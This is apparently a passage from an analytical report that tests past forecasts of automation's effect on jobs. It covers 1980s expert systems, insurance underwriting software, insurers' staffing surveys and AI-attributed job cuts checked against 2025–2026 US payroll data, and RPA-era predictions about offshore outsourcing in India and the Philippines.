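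The founders had planned to reuse the design of Prospector, a program that estimated the likelihood of finding mineral deposits. That design was far from adequate, and the new system took many years longer than they had expected. The finished program ran on IBM mainframes, which all the customers used. It showed analysts the large forms they were used to, and changing one figure updated the others. Where a figure was uncertain, such as next year's profit, the program calculated with a range of probabilities. It could also show which factors had mattered most to a recommendation, and managers sometimes used this to check how staff had reached a decision.

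Customers paid $1 million to $3 million for the first licence and about 15 percent a year after that. By the late 1980s the company was profitable, and Hart put its annual revenue at $10 million to $20 million. It had customers in four countries and many thousands of users, mostly credit officers and underwriters. The program helped these users make decisions but was not a substitute for them.

In January 1990 the founders estimated that they had enough cash to last a year without a sale. They sold nothing for a year, and Hart closed the company in early 1991. He blamed a recession that hit financial firms especially hard. Purchases this large needed approval from a chief executive or chairman, and in 1990 they were refusing all nonessential expenses. Hart denied that hype or disappointment with AI had played a part. As a founder of a failed company, he had some reason to blame the economy,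 but the Commerce Department also attributed much of the AI vendors' losses in these years to the mainframe collapse.

Syntelligence's software stayed in use after the company closed. The company's largest customer, Britain's biggest property and casualty insurer (later known as Royal and Sun Alliance), had thousands of users to support, so it bought the assets, hired many of the technical staff, and kept the system going for quite a few years. A count of surviving vendors would have missed this continued use.

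### How long the early systems lasted

Gill tested survival more systematically, using a telephone survey to trace some of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and collect details about each one. The systems had been built in the early and mid-1980s. Between 1987 and 1992 most of them fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

If a third of the systems lasted five years, an average of about 20 percent of those remaining disappeared each year. At that rate, half of any batch would be gone in a little over three years. A forecaster who assumed that new systems would save labour for ten years would have been wrong about most of them.

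Gill found that the most important causes of failure were managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Most of the programs had not failed technically or cost more than they were worth. In underwriting, poor maintenance could be enough to end a system's use. When medical evidence changes or the insurer launches a new product, someone has to revise the rules. If the only person who understands them has left, the program's advice becomes less reliable and underwriters go back to the manual.

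The true survival rate may have been lower than a third, because systems whose owners had closed were presumably harder to trace by telephone and the catalogue listed systems that somebody had thought worth reporting. But these were some of the first commercial expert systems, and companies may have learned to build longer-lasting ones.

A company may retire a program that has already paid for itself, so disuse does not always mean that a system was a waste of money. Some of the technology also survived under other names. A Computer History Museum summary of another session at the pioneers' meeting describes how companies absorbed it into existing products as "business rules" and other features. In the mid-1990s, a company might have told a researcher that it had no expert systems, even if it ran thousands of if-then rules.

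Researchers also disagree about how much support from managers mattered. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises several earlier studies. One study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company Du Pont found that success depended on how important the problem was, who built the system and which software tool they used, but it found no clear effect of managerial support. A smaller study of six systems at three companies did find an effect. Most of the Du Pont systems were very small and had a single developer, so they probably needed less support from managers than an underwriting system that hundreds of people had to use.

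### Why published successes mislead

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* is much more favourable. It counts 440 expert systems in use, based on articles published in those years. Many of them cut the time for a task from days to hours, minutes or seconds. Other benefits included more consistent decisions and better customer satisfaction, and the survey concludes that expert systems had "become indispensable tools for effective management".

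The two studies can both be accurate because they measure different things. Articles usually describe a system soon after it goes into use, and their writers rarely publish a follow-up when the company switches it off. Nurminen and colleagues observed that most published descriptions covered either prototypes or systems that had been used only briefly. If the 440 systems lasted as well as those in the 1987 catalogue, about 150 of them would still have been thriving five years later.

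An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose companies build 100 systems, of which 60 go into use. The developers of the best 20 write articles about them, and five years later seven of those 20 are still running. A survey of the articles would find 20 successes and no failures, while a follow-up of the same 20 systems would find that about a third survived. A follow-up of all 100 would probably find an even smaller share, but nobody has a list of them.

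The published systems were also a small part of the several thousand that the Cutter newsletter estimated were in use in early 1990. Developers had more to gain from writing about programs that worked. Companies may have kept some good systems secret, though, so the unpublished ones were not necessarily worse in every respect.

Digital Equipment's R1, a program that worked out the configuration of the company's computers, was regarded as the field's major success. Yet Clifford and colleagues wrote in 1985 that its development had reportedly cost far more than its current or expected benefits. Their information was second-hand, and the benefits may have grown later, but it shows how a system could be in routine use and still have lost money.

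The time savings reported in the published articles may also greatly overstate the labour saved. If an article reports that a decision now takes minutes instead of days, those days may include time the file spent waiting in someone's in-tray.

Surveys that asked companies directly, instead of relying on their articles, found modest systems. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins drew on a survey prepared for the Alvey Directorate, which ran a British government computing research programme. They found that the expert systems in operation were relatively simple, and urged companies to treat them as a step towards more significant ones. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of British organisations, reports very little use of the technology, often in routine roles. The researchers also interviewed 12 senior managers, who generally thought that British firms might lose competitive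 advantage by neglecting it.

### Which parts survived at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues could follow systems for longer than most researchers because they had helped to build them. Between 1986 and 1990 their group at Nokia, the Finnish technology company, developed eight expert systems that became its most influential and widely used. By 2002 they had fared as follows:

| System | Task | Fate by 2002 |
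|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | In use; an independent company took it over in 1989 |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface still in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Possibly in use; an independent company took it over in 1992 |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Production use ended in about 1997 |
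| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Production use ended in about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding information in technical documents | In use |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loan applications | Possibly in use at a Finnish bank |

Between three and five of the eight systems lasted more than ten years in some form. That is a better record than Gill found over five years, but these were the group's best systems, and their own developers evaluated them.

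Features that helped people often outlasted those meant to replace their judgment. The developers of RFT collected design rules from experienced engineers so that beginners could use them. They built a prototype easily, but the rules were hard to keep up to date and engineers found the automatic designs too inflexible, though the drawing tool remained in use. Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but most users preferred to move the activities around by hand. CabCon's rules could not produce a wide enough range of cables, and users had no convenient way to correct its designs.

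An abandoned system could still have been useful. Staff used DXCON to configure several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges, although some operations took about half an hour. Nokia stopped using it when the company's business in fixed exchanges declined.

MATIAS is the closest of the eight to insurance work. It contained a few thousand if-then rules for deciding on farm loans, which were subject to complicated Finnish regulations and state subsidies. Most of the rules already existed in documents, so the developers did not have to spend months interviewing an expert to get them. Lincoln National had the same advantage, since it started from its own manuals. When office work already follows written rules, builders of expert systems avoid one of the main obstacles they faced elsewhere, but they still have to maintain the system. MATIAS's developers had trouble testing and maintaining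 so many rules.

### Double work and decisions without a human

Distrust of the results gave many insurance underwriters another reason to limit their use of automated systems. Clifford and colleagues had anticipated this in 1985. An insurer receives so many applications that a program needs to work fast and without supervision, but many people thought expert systems would be trusted only alongside a human expert. To resolve this conflict, Clifford and colleagues proposed sorting applications into classes and handling each class differently.

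Celent's *Life Insurance Automated Underwriting*, a 25-year review by a firm that advises insurers on technology, is too sweeping about the first generation of "expert" underwriting software. Celent calls it "dead on arrival" and says the programs were black boxes with no user interface, needed special hardware, and had rules that only programmers could write. But Lincoln National's system could run on an ordinary personal computer, displayed the manual's reasoning and let experts overrule it, and 16 clients were using it in 1993.

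According to Celent, a new generation of underwriting software appeared about ten years after the first, with better interfaces, direct intake of laboratory data and the option for underwriters to override decisions. It still did not spread widely, because it was expensive to buy and to adapt to each company's practice, and underwriters distrusted it. Many of them reviewed the program's result and then evaluated the whole case again by hand to check that they reached the same risk class.

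This meant that a program intended to save labour created more work. Suppose an underwriter takes 20 minutes to evaluate a case by hand and five minutes to review the program's result. Doing both takes 25 minutes, a quarter more than before. The program saves time only if the underwriter stops repeating the evaluation for most cases. An insurer whose underwriters did both would have counted as an adopter, and its software might have been right almost every time, but its staff would have had more work.

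Distrust was not the only reason for checking. Braun told the Society of Actuaries that experienced underwriters could use Lincoln National's modules as a second opinion on complex or large cases. This use deliberately adds a step to the decision, because a mistake on a large policy costs far more than an underwriter's time.

An insurer saves the most labour when no underwriter sees the case. Genworth, a US insurer, sells long-term-care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home. By 2004 its software was deciding 19 percent of applications for this insurance with no human involved. DeTore and colleagues gave a figure of 5 to 9 percent for clean cases in the 1980s, but the two figures cover different kinds of insurance, so they do not show a trend.

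The 19 percent of applications decided automatically also account for less than 19 percent of the work, because they are the easiest ones. If an easy case takes an underwriter 10 minutes and any other case takes 30, automating 19 easy cases out of 100 saves 190 of 2,620 minutes, or about 7 percent. An insurer whose applications grew by 8 percent would then need about as many underwriters as before. This is one way automatic decisions could spread while the number of underwriters kept rising, as it has in the United States since 2012.

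Celent reports that in current systems, business staff can change the rules themselves and managers can check thousands of decisions with data instead of auditing hundreds by hand. That removes some of the reasons for double work. Celent also found that insurers with little automation had four times the rate of incomplete or incorrect applications of those with moderate or high automation, took 30 percent longer to process a case and had almost twice as many case managers per underwriter.

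The last figure is the most relevant to jobs. Case managers do the supporting work on an application, so the comparison suggests that automation reduced their work more than it reduced underwriters' work. An insurer with ten underwriters might need nearly 20 case managers with little automation, but only about ten with more. The comparison does not show that the software caused the difference, because insurers that invest in automation may also be better organised in other ways or sell simpler policies. Celent also warned that its averages might not fit a particular company.

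## Executives' job-cut announcements and staffing plans, checked against payrolls

Executives decide whom their companies hire, so they should forecast staffing better than outside researchers or software vendors. Some announce a specific number of job cuts, and many more answer surveys about whether they expect to grow, hold or cut staff over the next 12 months. Researchers can check both against payroll counts, but the surveys have the longer record. Most cuts that insurers attribute to AI date from late 2025 and 2026, and few have reached their deadlines.

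### Insurance employment from 1987 to 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Finance and Insurance* (2025) reports 2.12 million jobs at US insurers, agencies and brokers in 1987 and 3.11 million in 2024, an increase of 47 percent. Average annual employment fell in 10 of those 37 years, each time by less than 2 percent. Employment hardly grew between 2003 and 2013. During the RPA wave, from 2012 to 2021, the industry gained 455,000 jobs, or 18 percent, though it might have gained more without RPA.

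These figures include self-employed people, whereas the Bureau's monthly payroll survey counts only employees, so its totals are lower. Employment on the payroll measure peaked at about 3.03 million in February 2025 and had fallen to nearly 2.94 million by July 2026, according to Becker's *Insurance industry losing jobs four times faster than last year* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Carriers and Related Activities* gives a preliminary figure of 2,917,800 for October 2026, 3.7 percent below the peak. *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reported a 13th straight monthly fall in November.

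Most of the loss is recent. The industry had 3,007,500 employees in October 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Insurance Carriers and Related Activities* (2026). It lost about 90,000 jobs, or 3.0 percent, over the next 12 months. Becker's calculated that losses averaged 8,200 a month in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 1,900 a month in 2025. From July to October they averaged about 6,700. By July the industry had lost slightly more jobs than the 87,000 it lost in the 2008 to 2011 downturn, in about half the time.

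The Bureau revises its monthly figures as more employers report. Hilton (2026), in *Insurance industry employment shows disturbing declines*, put the May 2026 loss at 10,700 jobs, and Becker's later put it at about 11,900. Revisions of that size could change the industry's estimated rate of decline but are too small to turn a 3 percent fall into growth.

### What insurers planned and what employment did next

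The Jacobson Group, which recruits staff for insurers, and Ward, a benchmarking firm now owned by the consultancy Aon, have surveyed insurers twice a year since July 2009. In mid-2012, as the industry was recovering from its long downturn, 54.5 percent of companies planned to add staff, according to The Jacobson Group's *U.S. Labor Study Indicates Sustainable Growth in Insurance Industry* (2012). The share was 66.3 percent in Claims Journal's *Insurance Labor Study Highlights Continued Staffing Growth, Low Unemployment* (2016) and 63 percent in The Jacobson Group's *Insurance Labor Study Highlights Competitive Labor Market* (mid-2018). It fell to 56 percent in InsuranceNewsNet's *56% Of Insurers Plan To Increase Staff Over The Next 12 Months* (2021), then reached a record 72 percent a few months later in The Jacobson Group's *Insurance Labor Market Study*.

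The table compares these and later results with industry-wide employment changes. For surveys up to 2023, the last column shows the change in average employment from the survey year to the next. That matches the 12 months after a mid-year survey fairly well, but it starts about six months late for the early 2016 and early 2022 surveys. The last two rows use payroll counts.

| Survey | Planned to add staff | Change in insurance employment afterwards |
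|---|---|---|
| Mid-2012 | 54.5% | +0.9% |
| Early 2016 | 66.3% | +2.0% |
| Mid-2018 | 63% | +3.6% |
| Mid-2021 | 56% | +2.2% |
| Early 2022 | 72% | +2.2% |
| Mid-2023 | 63% | +0.9% |
| Mid-2025 | 53% | −2.3% (June 2025 to June 2026) |
| Early 2026 | 50% | −2.1% (January to October 2026) |

The share of companies planning to add staff is a poor guide to employment. It was almost the same in mid-2012 and mid-2025, but employment rose after the 2012 survey and fell after the 2025 one. Until 2025, a forecaster could have done just as well by ignoring the survey and assuming that the industry would grow.

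The survey also projects a growth rate from the companies' plans and, a year later, compares it with the headcounts they report. Three editions give this comparison for the whole sample: The Jacobson Group's *2023 Semi-Annual Insurance Labor Market Study Results* (2023), *Q1 2025 Insurance Labor Market Study* (2025) and *Q3 2025 Insurance Labor Market Study* (2025). The 2025 figures cover only property and casualty insurers, which insure things like cars, homes and businesses, and come from Claims Journal's *AI May Be Tempering Insurer Hiring, New Analysis Shows* (2026).

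| Period | Growth planned | Growth reported | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 to July 2023 | 0.94% | 1.10% | 117% |
| January 2024 to January 2025 | 1.21% | 1.17% | 97% |
| July 2024 to July 2025 | 0.58% | 1.37% | 236% |
| January 2025 to January 2026, property and casualty only | 1.42% | 0.81% | 57% |

A press release for the 2026 survey said it "is regarded as an accurate predictor of the industry's staffing outlook", and the first two rows support that. Their forecasts were much more accurate than most of those in earlier sections. But the outcomes also come from the survey, so they cover only companies that chose to take part, and The Jacobson Group excludes outliers from the calculation. An insurer that lays off a quarter of its staff may be left out for that reason.

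The survey's own charts of federal data suggest the same problem. They appear to show employment at insurance carriers, excluding agencies and brokers, falling from 1.634 million in mid-2023 to 1.616 million in early 2025 and 1.607 million in mid-2025. If that reading is right, carriers as a whole were slowly losing staff while those in the survey reported growth of more than 1 percent a year, and the growth in the industry's total came from agencies and brokers.

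### Why the plans missed the decline

In January 2025 the surveyed companies' plans implied employment would grow by 1.08 percent in a year, but payrolls fell by 42,800, or 1.4 percent, according to The Jacobson Group's *February 2026* (2026), a monthly bulletin based on federal data. The realised share, meaning the actual change divided by the planned change, is about minus 130 percent.

Most of that error came from one part of the industry. The bulletin gives changes by type of company for the year to December 2025, and the January 2025 survey gives plans for two of the same groups:

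| | Planned for 2025 | Payrolls, year to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Property and casualty insurers | +1.42% | +1.2% |
| Life and health insurers | +0.42% | −2.4% |

Property and casualty insurers came close to their plans, at least according to the payroll figures. Life and health insurers expected slight growth but shrank. They made up only 16 percent of the companies in that survey, and the January 2026 survey covered roughly 10 percent of the industry's employees. A survey with so few life and health insurers was likely to miss a decline concentrated among them.

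The survey did contain a warning, though. In January 2024, 12 percent of life and health insurers planned to cut staff, and a year later 40 percent said they had done so. In July 2024, 6 percent planned cuts, and 30 percent made them over the following year. The percentages suggest samples of only about 10 to 17 companies, so either result could be chance. But in both periods more of these insurers cut staff than had planned to, and total employment did not peak until February 2025. Among property and casualty insurers, 10 percent planned cuts in the first period and 19 percent made them, while in the second 16 percent planned cuts and 9 percent made them.

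The survey also reports the share of companies that plan to add or cut staff, so most insurers can report growth while total employment falls. In July 2025, 66 percent of insurers with fewer than 300 employees planned to grow and 3 percent planned cuts, compared with 37 percent and 20 percent of those with more than 1,000. For example, if nine insurers with 1,000 employees each grew by 2 percent and one with 10,000 cut its staff by 10 percent, the ten together would lose 820 of their 19,000 jobs, or 4.3 percent, even though nine had added staff and the average company had grown by 0.8 percent.

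By January 2026 payrolls had been falling for months, but only 7 percent of insurers in the survey planned to reduce staff, down from 14 percent six months earlier. Claims Journal reported that the 43 percent planning no change was the highest share in 15 years. The plans implied growth of 0.91 percent over 12 months, according to The Jacobson Group's *Q1 2026 Insurance Labor Market Study Results Indicate Ongoing Stability* (2026). Life and health insurers were the most optimistic. Risk & Insurance's *Insurance Industry Poised for Modest Growth Despite Mounting Talent Challenges* (2026) reported that 65 percent of them planned to expand. But that segment lost 8,400 jobs between March and April alone, about nine-tenths of the industry's net loss for the month.

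The 7 percent is hard to reconcile with the payroll figures. If the companies planning cuts were of average size, they would have had to shed more than 40 percent of their staff to reduce total employment by 3 percent, even if every other company kept its headcount flat. The gap probably has three causes: a few very large insurers made many of the cuts, companies outside the survey also cut jobs, and many companies that planned to hold or grow ended up shrinking. Sellers (2026) pointed out the gap in *Insurers keep saying they're not cutting staff*, published in August, when the industry had lost nearly 70,000 jobs in a year.

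The July 2026 survey results were only slightly closer to the payroll figures. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Labor Market Study Shows Slowing Turnover and Modest Growth* (2026) reported that 49 percent of insurers planned to add staff and 11 percent planned cuts. Jeffrey Blair of The Jacobson Group thought many of those adding staff were filling vacant key positions, which would not raise headcount. The industry lost another 20,000 jobs in the three months after the survey.

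Job vacancies have been no more reliable as a sign of what employers intend. Finance and insurance companies had 138,000 openings in December 2025, the lowest in a decade. By the autumn of 2026 they had 443,000, according to *Insurance job openings surge to 443,000 even as insurers keep cutting staff* (Sellers, 2026), but hiring had barely changed and insurance payrolls were still falling. The figure also covers banks and securities firms, so some of the increase may not have come from insurers.

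### Cuts that companies attributed to AI

An announced job cut commits a company more than a survey answer does, because it usually comes with a budget and severance terms, and in much of Europe with formal talks with employee representatives. The table lists the insurance job cuts that were attributed at least partly to AI and for which executives or news reports gave a number. The details come from *AI is cutting insurance jobs* (Green, 2026) and *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (Claims Journal, 2026).

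| Company | Announced | Stated size | Deadline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrisure, US insurance broker | October 2025 | 400 accounting and back-office jobs | Not reported | Cut by June 2026 |
| Acrisure | May 2026 | 2,250 jobs, about 11% of staff | End of 2027, in phases | Under way |
| Allianz Partners, travel insurance and assistance | July 2026 | 1,500 to 1,800 jobs in Europe, 7 to 8% of staff | Not reported | Voluntary departures on offer in several countries |
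| Ergo, part of Munich Re | By July 2026 | About 1,000 jobs in Germany | Not reported | Not yet known |

Of the three unfinished cuts, only Acrisure's has both a size and a date. Its figures imply a workforce of about 20,500, so eliminating the 2,250 jobs it announced would leave about 18,200 employees at the end of 2027 if nothing else changed. If Acrisure buys other brokers, its headcount could rise even if it makes every cut. If it sells a business, it could appear to have cut more jobs than it announced. The fairest test would compare the jobs it eliminates with the 2,250 announced and record total headcount separately.

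Announcements like these will probably come true more often than outside forecasts, because the people making them control the outcome. But an executive who attributes a cut to AI is making a second claim, which can't be confirmed from headcount. Greg Williams, Acrisure's chief executive, told employees that client work that used to take days or weeks now took minutes. That may well be true of the tasks he had in mind, but, as with the expert systems of the 1980s, the labour saved could be much smaller than the time saved.

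Executives also have reasons to prefer this explanation. Jerry Theodorou of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Green that savings raise insurers' margins and, in turn, the share prices of listed insurers. Job cuts sound better if investors see them as a sign of efficiency than if high costs or lost customers forced them. Still, AI could plausibly automate the back-office tasks Green describes, such as accounting, routine claims and the standard financial returns that insurers file with state regulators.

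The announced cuts are also small next to the fall in payrolls. Acrisure's two rounds total 2,650 jobs, about 2 percent of the roughly 112,000 the US industry lost between February 2025 and October 2026. Many of the 2,650 had not yet been cut, and some may be outside the United States. The cuts at Allianz Partners and Ergo are in Europe, so they do not affect US payrolls. Other insurers have announced layoffs without citing AI, and many have presumably reduced their staff without announcing anything.

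Insurance executives were citing automation as a reason for job cuts before industry employment began to fall. In July 2023 it was already the most common reason insurers gave for planning to cut staff. Nine percent of all companies surveyed mentioned it, and only 10 percent planned any cuts. Average industry employment still rose by about 1 percent between 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, 11 percent of companies mentioned automation and 14 percent planned cuts.

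AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, asked insurers directly about AI in a separate survey. Hilton reported that 37 percent expected to use it to automate routine tasks and move employees to higher-value work, while only 9 percent expected a net reduction in headcount. The 9 percent figure is close to the 7 percent who planned cuts in The Jacobson Group's January survey. Both results suggest that most insurers saw AI as a way to get more from their existing staff, while the industry was already losing thousands of jobs a month.

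### What the payrolls can say about the cause

Payroll records show how many people an industry employs and roughly what kind of company employs them, but not why a job disappeared. Still, some explanations fit the pattern of losses better than others.

In the year to December 2025, employment fell at life and health insurers, reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) and claims firms, but rose at property and casualty insurers and, slightly, at agencies and brokers. If AI were the main cause of the losses, they should be widespread, because most insurers process applications and claims in similar ways and can buy similar software. A problem specific to health insurance, such as higher medical costs squeezing insurers' margins, would explain the uneven losses more easily. Employment at claims firms, which fell by 18.4 percent, depends heavily on the number of storms and fires.

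Evidence from the wider financial sector is also mixed. KBRA's *Latest Payrolls Data Suggests Bank Job Cuts May Continue* (2026) found that US banks had shed about 81,000 jobs since early 2023, before companies had made much use of AI agents, and that the losses had recently slowed. Securities and investment firms, whose analysts and administrators also work mainly with documents and data, added 40,200 jobs in the year to February 2026. Boesler and Prakash (2026), in *Tech and Finance Sectors Losing 28,000 Jobs Monthly Show AI Impact*, saw signs of AI's effect in the two sectors' combined losses of 28,000 jobs a month, of which insurance accounted for perhaps 8,000.

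Economists and analysts who follow insurers have offered less dramatic explanations for the cuts. Sridhar Manyem of AM Best attributed them to reorganisation and higher productivity, with insurers keen to control expenses after several years of heavy catastrophe losses. Michel Léonard, chief economist at the Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, saw them as cyclical. Léonard thought the small job losses of late 2025 could be due to companies not replacing people who left, but that the faster job losses from January 2026 signalled layoffs.

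Attrition could account for a good deal of the decline in payrolls even in 2026. In the year to July, 10.8 percent of employees at the insurers The Jacobson Group surveyed left, 7.6 percent voluntarily and 3.2 percent involuntarily. An insurer that replaced four out of five of them would shrink by about 2 percent in a year with no more dismissals than usual. The industry's unemployment rate fell from 3.3 percent in July to 1.9 percent in October 2026 while payrolls kept shrinking, so many of those who left had presumably retired or found other work. But the rate comes from a household survey and varies a lot from month to month.

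AI can reduce hiring even before it does any of the work. Jeff Rieder of Aon suggested that insurers were partly pausing their hiring plans to see how useful AI would be. If so, some of the decline reflects executives' forecasts about AI rather than its effects, and they could hire again if AI disappoints. Until then, payrolls would look the same whether AI had replaced workers or insurers were waiting to see if it could.

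Robert Hartwig, a former chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, also doubted that AI explained most of the losses. In *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* (Sellers 2026), he compares the situation to 1999, when insurers began selling policies online and commentators predicted that agents would soon be obsolete. The industry still employed about 459,000 sales agents in 2025. Hartwig did expect routine jobs to keep shrinking. Sellers found some support for this in claims departments, where insurers had cut back on entry-level hiring but kept senior adjusters for complicated cases. One would expect this pattern if software were taking over simple claims, and it is better evidence for an effect of AI than the change in total industry employment.

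Productivity figures may eventually help explain the fall in insurance jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the industry's output grew by 3.9 percent in 2025 and its output per hour by 3.0 percent, so hours worked still rose by nearly 1 percent. Output per hour had grown by 5.0 percent in 2022, 0.7 percent in 2023 and 1.3 percent in 2024, so the 2025 growth was good but not exceptional. In the year to October 2026, the number of jobs fell by 3.0 percent. If output kept growing by 3.9 percent, output per job would have had to rise by about 7 percent, faster than output per hour grew in any of the previous four years. Growth that fast would suggest that insurers were doing the same work with fewer people, whether because of AI or because managers under pressure to cut costs asked more of those who stayed. If output turns out to have stalled instead, a smaller workload would explain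 more of the decline.

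## Forecasts that automation would shrink outsourcing, checked against head counts

An insurer can also shrink its payroll by paying another company to process its claims, sometimes in Bangalore or Manila. Since the 1980s forecasters have made two opposite predictions about such work. One was that cheap telecommunications would send much of it abroad. The other, which spread with RPA after 2012, was that software robots would undercut offshore clerks, so outsourcing firms would need fewer people and some clients would bring their work home. The second prediction is fairly easy to check because there are yearly head counts for India and the Philippines, the two largest offshore locations.

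### Forecasts that office work would move abroad

Very few people did offshore office work in 1985. The Office of Technology Assessment found at least 12 US firms processing data in the Caribbean. About 2,300 people worked in such offices in four countries, roughly half of them sorting coupons at one site in Haiti. One airline flew its used ticket stubs to Barbados, where almost 300 staff typed in the details and sent them back by satellite. Other firms sent insurance and medical records abroad. Firms moved the work because wages were lower. One US firm paid its data-entry workers $9.50 an hour in the United States and about $2.10 in Barbados.

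The Office thought that offshore data entry could grow rapidly for 10 to 15 years, adding at least 1,000 to 2,000 jobs in the Caribbean over the next decade. But most of the experts it consulted agreed that good, affordable optical scanners would then end the business. The Office suggested that the business had an effective lifetime of 15 to 20 years, until some time between 2000 and 2005.

The forecast that offshore work would grow was right, although the growth was mostly in Asia and amounted to millions of jobs. The prediction about scanners looks wrong, because US employers still had more than 200,000 data-entry keyers in 2012. Scanners had not eliminated keying even where labour was expensive.

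Forrester Research, a US technology research firm, predicted in 2002 that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. US payroll counts do not record where a lost job went, so nobody can check this forecast exactly. The size of the industries that received the work gives a rough check. In 2015 India's IT and business-services industry employed about 3.5 million people and the Philippines' about 1 million. Forrester's figure equals nearly three-quarters of those jobs, but both industries also served clients outside the US, including Indian companies. Even allowing for the American work that went to other countries, the forecast was probably too high, though not wildly so.

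In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22 to 29 percent of US jobs could be moved abroad, either already or within a decade or two. The estimate measures exposure to offshoring, since Blinder did not predict how many jobs would go. According to Atalay, it is based on the idea that jobs done face to face or on site, such as child care or short-order cooking, are harder to move. The closest thing to a published check is Atalay's audit, where the index that draws on Blinder's ratings explained only 6.5 percent of the variation in job growth.

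Atalay's figures also show that the jobs at risk from offshoring were mostly different from those at risk from automation. The correlation between the offshoring index and Frey and Osborne's automation scores was only 0.10. A forecast that robots would replace offshore workers therefore concerned jobs at risk from both, which in practice meant routine clerical and support work that companies had already sent abroad.

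### RPA as a rival to offshore staff

Fersht and Slaby (2012), of the outsourcing analyst firm HfS Research, predicted in *Robotic Automation Emerges as a Threat to Traditional Low-Cost Outsourcing* that cheap software robots would "eventually supplant many offshore FTEs". They gave no date or number. According to HfS Research's *Greetings from Robotistan, outsourcing's cheapest new destination*, the evidence came from two enthusiastic early customers of the RPA vendor Blue Prism, a wireless carrier and a large outsourcing provider.

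The argument rested on cost. KPMG's *Bots in the back office* (2016) estimated that a robot cost about a third as much as an offshore employee. If that were the whole cost of automating a job, companies would have had little reason to keep paying people abroad for routine work.

In 2016, HfS Research's *Digital labor will trim 1.4 million global services jobs by 2021* set out three scenarios for the world's IT services and BPO workers, whose number it put at close to 16 million. In the conservative scenario, companies went on using RPA as they already did. In the aggressive one, automation reached a wider range of skills. In the middle scenario, which HfS considered the most likely, companies adopted more RPA and other automation software. Low-skilled jobs would then fall by 30 percent in five years, while medium-skilled jobs would rise by 8 percent and high-skilled jobs by 56 percent, for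 a net loss of 9 percent, or 1.4 million jobs.

HfS Research's *Automation Impact* explains the model and gives results by country. The firm sorted workers into the three skill levels and gave each level a growth rate linked to market growth. It then estimated how much of each level's work software would take over, how likely this was, and when. Low-skilled workers were those doing simple, entry-level tasks that followed a set process.

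| Forecast for 2021 | Low-skilled jobs | Medium- and high-skilled jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −640,000 (−28%) | +160,000 (+14%) | −14% |
| United States | −770,000 (−33%) | +173,000 (+7%) | −12% |
| United Kingdom | −200,000 (−27%) | +131,000 (+16%) | −4% |
| Philippines | least affected | +48% | +8% |

HfS expected India to lose more jobs than the Philippines because India had more back-office processing and IT support, while Filipino workers mostly spoke to customers. Tech Wire Asia's *Low on manpower* reports that HfS forecast a fall in India's low-skilled jobs from 2.28 million in 2015 to 1.64 million in 2021, and in all jobs from 3.39 million to 2.91 million. NASSCOM, the Indian industry's trade association, objected that the forecast might underestimate the jobs that new technology would create.

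Phil Fersht of HfS called the firm's numbers "very conservative" beside those of Gartner and McKinsey, and expected ordinary staff turnover to absorb most of the job losses. A year later, HfS Research's *Automation to impact 750,000 low skilled Indian jobs* softened the forecast slightly, to a fall of 7.5 percent by 2022, from 16 million jobs to 14.8 million. It assumed that the use of RPA and AI would grow exponentially, although barely half of users were satisfied with what they had. domain-b's *Automation to take away 7 lakh low-skilled IT jobs by 2022* (2017) reported the revised forecast for India as a drop from 3.65 million jobs in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2022.

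### Jobs in India and the Philippines since 2015

India's industry kept adding jobs. Government replies to parliament put its employment at 3.5 million in 2014–15 (Lok Sabha's *Demand for IT Professional* (2015)), 3.7 million in 2015–16 (Parliament of India) and 4.14 million in 2018–19 (Rajya Sabha (2020)). NASSCOM's *Job creation and Hiring in Indian IT-BPM industry* gives 4.5 million for March 2021. Later Indian counts come from IBEF's *IT and BPM* (2024) and Outlook Business' *Indian tech industry revenues to grow 6.1% to $315 bn in FY26*. The Philippine figures come from *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the country's trade association, except the 2015 figure, which is HfS's own round number.

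| Millions of jobs | India (year to March) | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | about 1 |
| 2016 | 3.7 | 1.15 |
| 2019 | 4.14 | 1.30 |
| 2021 | 4.5 | 1.45 |
| 2023 | 5.4 | 1.70 |
| 2025 | 5.82 | 1.89 |
| 2026 | 5.95 (estimate) | 1.94 (forecast) |

HfS predicted that India would lose 480,000 jobs by 2021, but India gained about 1 million, a realised share of about minus 210 percent. The 2017 revision, which predicted a loss of 450,000 jobs between 2016 and 2022, was less accurate. IBEF's figures imply about 5.1 million jobs in March 2022, a gain of 1.4 million and a realised share of about minus 310 percent.

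HfS correctly predicted growth in the Philippines but greatly underestimated it. Its forecast of 8 percent growth amounts to about 80,000 jobs, and the industry added 300,000 between 2016 and 2021 alone. HfS was also right that the Philippines would do better than India in percentage terms, though the difference over those five years was small (26 percent against 22 percent). For the two countries together, HfS predicted a net loss of 400,000 jobs, but they gained at least 1.3 million, a realised share of about minus 325 percent.

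There is no official worldwide count, but the forecast for the global total was almost certainly wrong too. India and the Philippines had about 4.5 million of the 15 million workers that HfS counted in 2015, and they gained 1.3 million by 2021. For the total to fall by 1.4 million over that period, the rest of the world would have had to lose 2.7 million of its 10.5 million jobs, or about a quarter. HfS expected a loss of only 12 percent in the United States and 4 percent in Britain.

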